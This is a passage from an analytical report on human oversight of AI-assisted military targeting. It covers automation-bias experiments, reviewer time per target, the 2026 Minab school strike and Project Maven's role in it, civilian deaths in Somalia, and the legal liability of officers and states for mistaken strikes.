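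The same tracking test applies to an intelligence record. Suppose a yard holds missile launchers and its record is accurate. The test is whether the yard would come off the target list if the army moved out and a bus company moved in. If nothing would prompt anyone to check again, the arrangement fails even while the record is still accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will respond perfectly, and hold that the reliability required depends on the system's purpose.

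Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Tracing differs from traceability, because an army could reconstruct every step of a strike and still find that nobody involved had understood the software.

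Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a possible case in which the programmers know the system's limits well but assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the system. Everyone acts in good faith, but no one has both the understanding of the system and the sense of responsibility. Giving commanders the error rates would help, as would giving engineers a duty to object when someone uses their model in the wrong conditions, but more logging would not.

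Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier failure. A pilot whose automated systems leave no way to avoid a collision may still be to blame for not checking before take-off that the systems would allow a proper response. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if those people failed in their duties, the responsibility may pass to them. By the same reasoning, target reviewers should find out before their first shift whether they will be able to check and refuse targets, and designers should make this easy to determine.

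An attack can be under meaningful control and still be wrong. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and uses it anyway, can satisfy both conditions for meaningful control. The attack is then deliberate and unlawful, and the commander is clearly responsible for it.

Views also differ on when a person must make the decision. Some scholars insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack. Another view is that following NATO's targeting procedures is sufficient, even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close in time, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders enough understanding. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general might have to judge, among other things, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether an enemy could tamper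 with its software and how well its operators are trained.

The two conditions were written for autonomous systems, but they also suit software that advises. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, uses them to discuss clinical decision-support programs. The complaint in its title also applies to targeting, because a reviewer who sees only one proposed target and the reasons for striking it cannot tell which other explanations of the evidence the software passed over.

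### How people respond to wrong advice

A person reviewing a machine's output may accept it without enough checking, which is called automation bias, or reject it when they should accept it, which is called algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recall that failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems helped cause two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and that crews' established practice was to favour the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988, when the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

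Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In most rounds, they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been "extensively" tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

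People with a little knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed. The estimated chance that participants would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. This supports training reviewers thoroughly, since a short introduction might leave them more trusting than no training at all. But some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not always a mistake.

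In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission in which a robot gave participants worthless advice. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. The robot gave its opinion, disagreeing with them at random half the time. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

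| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, someone who always deferred to the robot would have been right only when their first answer was wrong, or about 35% of the time. The participants did little better. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Even a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements, so a plain display does little to stop people from deferring too readily.

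The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had only a faint memory to rely on, never learned whether they had been right, and rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also had no way to discover that it was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The result is most relevant to reviewers who have neither independent evidence nor any knowledge of the software's error rate.

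### Evidence from military participants

The later study by Kahn and colleagues suggests there is reason to expect military personnel to do the aircraft task differently from civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of civilians by saying there was no such reason. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds counted, against 9.0% for the civilians.

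Those percentages understate how often both groups accepted wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they found that cadets accepted about 8% of the wrong recommendations they could have checked, and civilians about 18%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This is probably not true, though it would be a serious problem if it were. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 rounds. The study counts 1,592, so it appears to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A participant who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.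 Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. People who barely do better than chance have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

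Less reassuringly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it often would be. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description did not help cadets judge it. A reviewer who trusts a model because it has passed its tests needs to know whether those tests covered the conditions in which it is being used.

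*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions that involved an ethical conflict, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly. This is some evidence against the view that people will blindly defer to machines, but people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. They may also be warier of a machine's moral opinion than of its claim that a vehicle is a launcher.

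Civilian samples cannot show how trained analysts behave in a real headquarters, and it is unclear whether analysts would do better or worse. Analysts know their subject, can consult colleagues and may face an inquiry if they are wrong. But they work long shifts under orders, often with software that is usually right. A review of earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, so they are a poor guide to how people use software that makes one mistake in 50.

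Experiments with cadets fill only part of this gap, since the cadets are students with an average age of 22. None of these experiments tested experienced targeting staff reviewing full target folders over a whole shift. They also tested individuals, whereas a headquarters might instruct its staff to trust the software more than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault would then lie with the organisation rather than the operator's bias.

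The aircraft and drone experiments may also understate the problem because participants gave their own answer before receiving advice, whereas staff who use a targeting platform usually begin with its recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The software could, for example, require a reviewer to record what an image shows before it reveals its own label.

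### How many minutes each target gets

All of this takes time. To estimate how much time reviewers might have, suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers and 1,000 proposed targets to review in 24 hours, the daily number that Manson gives for Maven before it used language models. The number of reviewers is invented because the real one is not public.

If all 20 worked for 24 hours without rest, they would have 28,800 minutes between them, or about 29 minutes for each target. More realistic assumptions reduce this quickly:

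| Arrangement | Reviewer's time per target |
|---|---|
| All 20 work 24 hours without rest | 29 minutes |
| Each works one 12-hour shift | 14 minutes |
| As above, and two people must check every target | 7 minutes each |
| As above, and a quarter of each shift goes on meals, handovers and waiting for data | 5 minutes each |

Five minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar station in the desert is still there, but is unlikely to be enough to find out who uses a building in a town. At Maven's later rate of 5,000 targets a day, the time per target in the last row would fall to about one minute.

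If a proper check takes 30 minutes and two people must do it separately, reviewing 1,000 targets a day requires 1,000 hours of work. If each reviewer has nine useful hours in a shift, the headquarters would need about 111 reviewers. With only 20, it could properly review 180 targets a day, a little over half the average daily number that the United States struck in Iran.

The person who gives final approval has even less time. One commander who approved all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of such brief reviews are probably incorrect. Commanders can delegate approvals, and those who don't rely on their staff's checks.

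Average review times can mislead, since sensible reviewers would spend two minutes on an isolated radar and an hour on a building beside a market. But if the software sorts the easy cases from the hard ones, its mistakes also affect how carefully people check for them. A clinic that the database lists as a barracks could get only a quick review. It would be safer to sort cases by facts that don't depend on the identification, such as how close the site is to homes and how long ago anyone confirmed its use.

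### The case for faster decisions

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The arithmetic of review time supports their concern when targeting rates are high, but it does not show that every fast decision is bad.

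The military case for speed is serious. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, units such as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Delay can also kill people, for example when a drone finds what looks like a launcher that will fire in ten minutes. A 30-minute review will save the passengers if the vehicle is a bus, but if it is a launcher, it will fire before the review ends.

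Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, explains why this pressure will probably grow. In air combat, the time to respond may become shorter than the time a person needs to decide. An enemy can also jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country removes human oversight to gain an advantage, others have a strong incentive to follow.

These arguments are strongest for moving targets and for defence against incoming attacks. They are much weaker for buildings, which will still be there after a second check. Most of the review can be done before the opening night of a war, even if that night may require hundreds of strikes at once. Fixed sites tend to come from long-standing lists, so the 20 hypothetical reviewers, properly checking 180 targets a day between them, could review 2,000 in less than two weeks. Only a search of new images for recent changes would remain just before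 the attack.

Faster software can also allow more time for checking, if commanders choose to use the saved time that way. If Maven saves two hours of staff time on a target, a headquarters could spend one of them on two separate half-hour checks and still finish an hour sooner.

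## Strikes on civilians that inquiries have examined

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had once been part of a military compound, and American analysts had about nine years before the war to notice the change. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175. If the Iranian figure is right, the strike was the US military's deadliest incident for civilians since 1991, Stewart and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

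The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of the public account of the decisions behind the strike comes from officials who described the inquiry anonymously, mainly to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's articles and other outlets summarised them, so accounts that agree may all come from the same few people.

### What changed at the site, and who noticed

The evidence about the building does not depend on those officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances, apparently complete by 2017, dividing it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

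The base next to the school may still have been in use. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Stewart and Ali write that archived copies of the school's website place it beside a Guard compound. Both descriptions could be roughly right. If so, a reviewer could have correctly judged that the compound was still military but missed that one walled-off part of it had changed, which may be how the error survived. Reviewers would have had to check each building separately to catch the change.

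At least one analyst studying possible targets in Iran saw the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to unnamed people familiar with the inquiry cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

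The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system, MARS. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The problem extends beyond Iran, as some American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

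Connecting the tools would have given planners access to the 2019 remark, but the later reviews suggest that this might not have been enough. Several people looked at the building after 2019 and did not change its classification. When a remark contradicts a database entry, a named person also has to be given the task of correcting the entry or explaining why it stands.

The age of the imagery is unclear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But an image seven years old at the time of the strike would date from about early 2019, after the walls had gone up and the football pitch had appeared. The images may have been older than reported, in which case reviewers needed new ones. Or they may have shown the building without making its use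 obvious, and if the playground was visible, reviewers needed more time or better training. The capture dates in the target folder would show which explanation is right.

### From the database to the strike

The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list of targets. According to officials involved in the inquiry, staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification as a Guard facility. It became one of the targets recommended for the first day.

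The same officials said that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when striking planned targets than when responding to an attack, especially if the country chose to start the operation.

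One review that might have caught the error is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence supports a target's description. The Decoder describes it as optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Centcom asked for it, though Centcom did review its targets in some way. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017.

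The other is a review by specialists in civilian harm. The Biden administration set up a programme for this in 2022, after the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021. The programme called for mapping where civilians were around a target in real time and analysing the risks before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut some of the civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

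No member of that team reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though no rule required them. If each review took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person about three months of full-time work. Even a full team might have missed the school if it had started from the same database entry, and officials said they could not tell whether its checks would have been enough.

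The missiles probably hit where the planners intended. United Nations investigators found that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. A weapons inspector who examined pictures of fragments from the site for Drop Site News judged that all of them appeared to come from Tomahawks. The main thing left to explain is therefore how the school was identified as a target.

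### The unpublished report

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. Cooper then ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. According to one person familiar with the matter, the investigators submitted their work in April, and Centcom was still reviewing it in late June. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

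Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon continued to describe it as ongoing. In October, advisers to Hegseth said they planned to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. The report does not appear to have been released by early December.

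The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. That period might not start as long as the Pentagon maintains that the work is unfinished. The Senate's draft is also intended to force the report's release.

The physical evidence and the accounts of the inquiry both indicate that an American missile hit the school. President Trump has cast doubt on this, and said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

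### Which link each explanation blames

Early coverage focused on whether Anthropic's model Claude had picked the school. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, argues that this was the wrong question, because the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. Since then, officials and the company have given explanations that blame different links:

| Explanation | Link it blames | Record that would test it |
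|---|---|---|
| People kept bad records | The database entry, which nobody corrected after 2019 | The entry's full edit history, and the notes from each later review |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | The checks that people made before the strike | Logs of what reviewers opened, and the training they had received |
| The data were the government's responsibility, not Palantir's | The information staff put into Maven | The contract, and every warning Maven displayed or suppressed |
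| Leaders allowed too little time and too few staff | The planning orders and the cuts to review teams | The deadlines, the staffing plans and any refused request for a review |

The first accounts blamed human record-keeping. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti's sources said that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, an error that AI would be unlikely to make. Both accounts predate the full investigation. Later news of the 2019 remark corrected Albergotti's account by showing that a person had seen the changes, but that this knowledge had not reached the database.

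AI might well have found the school, which appeared in an Iranian business listing, if it had access to the analyst's tool, recent images or the public internet. A program that searched only the target database would have found the same wrong classification that people found. A person with the wider access could have found the school too, but software can repeat the search for thousands of targets without fatigue.

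Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. A fair test would be to run it on the Minab folder as it stood on 27 February, mixed with hundreds of other old folders whose correct answers are known, and count the false alarms. If it flagged half of all targets, it would catch the school, but busy reviewers might soon learn to ignore it.

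Officials involved in the inquiry also blamed over-reliance on AI. They said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, though it is not clear why. The expectation may reflect automation bias or a reasonable mistake about what the product did. It contributed to the strike only if it led someone to skip a check they would otherwise have made, and the public accounts do not identify such a check. Viewing logs could show, for example, whether reviewers stopped opening recent images after Maven arrived.

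Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that what users think such tools do often differs from what the contract specifies. Palantir has an interest in avoiding blame, and the evidence that could contradict its account is in a report the Pentagon has not released. The company would share the blame if its trainers or manuals led staff to expect warnings about old data, but if staff assumed this on their own, the command should have corrected them.

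Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. They were describing the whole campaign, not Minab specifically. But a program that works as designed can still contribute to a mistake, for example by retrieving a stored classification that is wrong.

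The sources also disagree about how the school got onto the list. The Arms Control Association, describing a preliminary Centcom assessment, says the school was put on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. Albergotti thinks it had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. The Los Angeles Times reports that it went into Maven as a potential target and came out as a recommended one, which would fit either account. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The nomination record would show who or what first proposed the site, and whether Maven's ranking moved it up to the first day.

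These explanations are compatible. If the database entry had been correct, the short deadline and the trust in Maven would probably have done no harm at this site. But any database covering decades of foreign buildings will contain outdated entries, and the military had reviews because it knew this. Blaming only the database would excuse the people who decided how much checking to do.

The known failures at Minab all involve an intelligence record and the checks on it, not training data. No public account describes a recognition model mistaking the school for a barracks. If a model did examine images of the site, its stored output would show what it detected, and investigators could then ask about its training.

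### The vehicle near Barisha

On 18 November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published a joint investigation by the journalist Namir Shabibi into Maven's early years. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), begins with the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria, in October 2019.

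A farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends about 300 metres from the compound. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for this part, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit Barakat's vehicle, killing his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

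The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, so NPR's original reporting could not have examined it.

If the account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a better training set would not have made it less likely to do so. The mistake was concluding that the people inside were a threat, which detecting a vehicle cannot show. The case also suggests that missing fewer objects does not always make software safer. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, and its passengers might have reached home. Each additional object that software finds near a battle also gives someone another decision to make, often within minutes.

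The unreleased review may not resolve this. An investigator would need the stored detection, the video and a record of what the commander was told. If the message was "vehicle, 300 metres south", the commander had to judge whether the vehicle was hostile, but if the commander was told it was an enemy vehicle, someone, or some program, had already added a conclusion that the image could not support.

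### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The investigation also looks for a wider pattern in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives Airwars' figures for the two years on either side. The last row of this table follows from the first two:

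| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which a few unusually deadly attacks could explain. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in four.

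The counts are also uncertain. The two periods together have at least 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the whole campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of 91, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The new investigation therefore seems to have used a broader standard or revised figures. The US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths over the whole campaign. A constant undercount would not distort the comparison much, but better local reporting after 2017 could make the second period look worse than it was.

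The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without Maven.

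The Intercept (2025) reported that casualty counts also rose in other American war zones, including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, after Trump relaxed the targeting rules. The rule change is therefore a plausible cause, but this does not rule out Maven, since Iraq and Syria received the software in the same month as Somalia. Afghanistan and Yemen would make a better comparison if the Pentagon disclosed when they received it.

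Maven's arrival date is also a poor measure of its use, because special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and sometimes below 10%, though those figures may not apply to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. This helps explain why the military tried immature software there, but it does not show how many strikes depended on it.

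Maven could have contributed to the deaths without misidentifying anything. Its purpose included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, and the number of strikes did rise. But looser rules would also have increased the number of strikes, so the totals don't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to Maven. It would be somewhat better to compare three periods: before the rules changed, after they changed but before Maven arrived, and after Maven arrived. However, the middle period was short and may contain too few strikes to be informative.

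The same problem applies to the claim that Maven made strikes safer. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures don't support this, because recorded deaths per strike rose after Maven was introduced. The software could still have prevented some deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused, but Shabibi found no evidence that it did.

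Investigators could assess AI's effect by comparing strikes that used it with similar strikes conducted under the same rules without it, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know. After an American strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. Yet an official had said the AI system Maven contributed to that night's strikes. Both statements could be true if Maven helped only with other targets, but confirming this would require a record for each target.

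Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, says in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. The minimum record described earlier would show this. Even a yes-or-no entry for each strike, with the date and the rules then in force, would let researchers repeat the Somalia comparison without learning what any target was.

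## Who is legally liable for a mistaken strike

After a mistaken strike, victims' families could in principle seek redress from the officer who approved it, that officer's commanders, the state, or the companies that supplied the software and its data. A different legal test applies to each of these parties, and an AI error affects each test differently. Criminal courts try individuals and usually require proof of what the defendant knew. A claim against a state may not require that proof, but often no court can hear it. The law professor Gabor Rona notes in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that some violations of the rules of armed conflict are not war crimes, so a state can break the law even if none of its soldiers commits a crime.

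### The officer who approves the strike

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A prosecutor must prove intent and knowledge. For an attack on a building, this means the officer chose it as the target and knew it was civilian. The statute also treats officers as intending a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

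An officer misled by software therefore has a strong defence. A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if the officer therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. In the hypothetical strike on the bus yard, a commander who sincerely believed that the yard held missile launchers committed no crime under the Rome Statute, however careless it was not to open the image. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges may doubt that anyone sincerely made an absurd one. The language model's brief, apparently based on two sources, would be excellent evidence for the defence. The log would help the prosecution, however, if it showed that the commander had opened the image, seen rows of buses and approved the target anyway.

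The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses a different word. It makes certain attacks on civilians a serious crime when someone commits them "wilfully". According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, this covers recklessness, meaning that a person accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The two tests can give different answers about the bus yard:

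| What the officer thought | Crime under the Rome Statute? | "Wilful" on the 2003 reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that it was a bus depot | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious chance that it was, and approved the strike anyway | Probably not | Yes |
| Never considered it, though a careful officer would have | No | Generally no |

Many mistakes involving software probably belong in the last two rows, and which row applies may depend on what the army told its staff. An officer who knows that most of a model's launcher flags are wrong and approves a strike based on one flag has accepted a large risk of hitting something harmless. An officer who saw only "launcher, 91%" may not have known about that risk. An army could therefore protect its officers from prosecution by not telling them the error rate, which is a good reason to examine the conduct of whoever withheld it.

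National military law sets a lower standard for liability. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes the lawyer Joseph Orenstein, who recommends charges under Article 92 of the American military code. The article covers failure to obey orders and dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school. The charge fits a reviewer who never opened the image. It is harder to use against one who had 43 seconds per target, because that reviewer can argue that nobody could have done the duty in that time.

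Armed forces often deal with such failures without a trial. In October 2015, an American gunship crew looking for a different building attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), the crew either had no list of protected sites on board or failed to check it, and commanders at headquarters did not compare the coordinates with their own list. The American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It said that the attack was not a war crime because the errors were unintentional. That argument is sound under the Rome Statute, but not if recklessness is enough to make an attack a war crime.

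The International Criminal Court (ICC) lacks jurisdiction over the Minab strike because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, but that could also expose Iranian officials to prosecution. The court does have jurisdiction in Gaza, because Palestine is a member. Other countries can prosecute some war crimes under universal jurisdiction, wherever they took place, but they would need custody of the suspect and access to the secret evidence.

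Lawfare describes the American military's inquiry into Minab as a commander-directed investigation, meant to establish facts and recommend further action. Prospect notes that such an inquiry can lead to disciplinary sanctions, but individuals may face none even if it finds that something went wrong.

### What the UN mission concluded about Minab

The fullest legal assessment of Minab so far comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters. Its members are independent experts, not UN staff, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) points out. In a report published on 17 September 2026, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity and the United States of war crimes.

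The mission found that the school was a clearly identifiable civilian building, with no evidence of military use, and that American forces had failed to check this adequately. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Public accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry, however, emphasize the building's outdated classification. Both explanations could be true, but they require different evidence. Investigators would need to know who reported the commander's presence and when, and who last checked the building.

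The mission concluded that this was "more than mere negligence". In its view, the United States recklessly targeted the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also considered the "deprioritisation" of work to reduce civilian harm, as shown in public statements by the president and the defence secretary.

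It is unclear who was aware of this. A state can be treated as knowing what its staff know between them, but a criminal court has to find that the individual defendant had the knowledge. The analyst who noticed the changes at the site in 2019 did not order the strike, and the officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's remark. To convict one of these officers of a crime of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer recognised a substantial risk. Knowing that the target list contained old entries that nobody had checked might be enough, but the public evidence does not show what any particular officer knew.

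Amnesty International (2026) had made a similar distinction in March. It said, as quoted by Common Dreams, that a failure to identify the school would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of the law. If the attackers knew the school was there and attacked without taking all feasible precautions, such as striking at night, it said they would have recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which would require a war-crimes investigation. The mission's finding lies between these two scenarios because it rests on awareness of a risk rather than knowledge of the school.

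The mission's conclusion that the attack was indiscriminate is also open to question. The protocol mainly uses this term for attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, or that use weapons which cannot be aimed at one. At Minab, guided missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. The mission itself found that the school was the intended point of impact, which seems to fit a direct attack on a civilian object better. In the mission's defence, someone who has not checked what a building is can hardly claim to have aimed at a military objective. But if that reasoning always applied, every careless misidentification would count as an indiscriminate attack.

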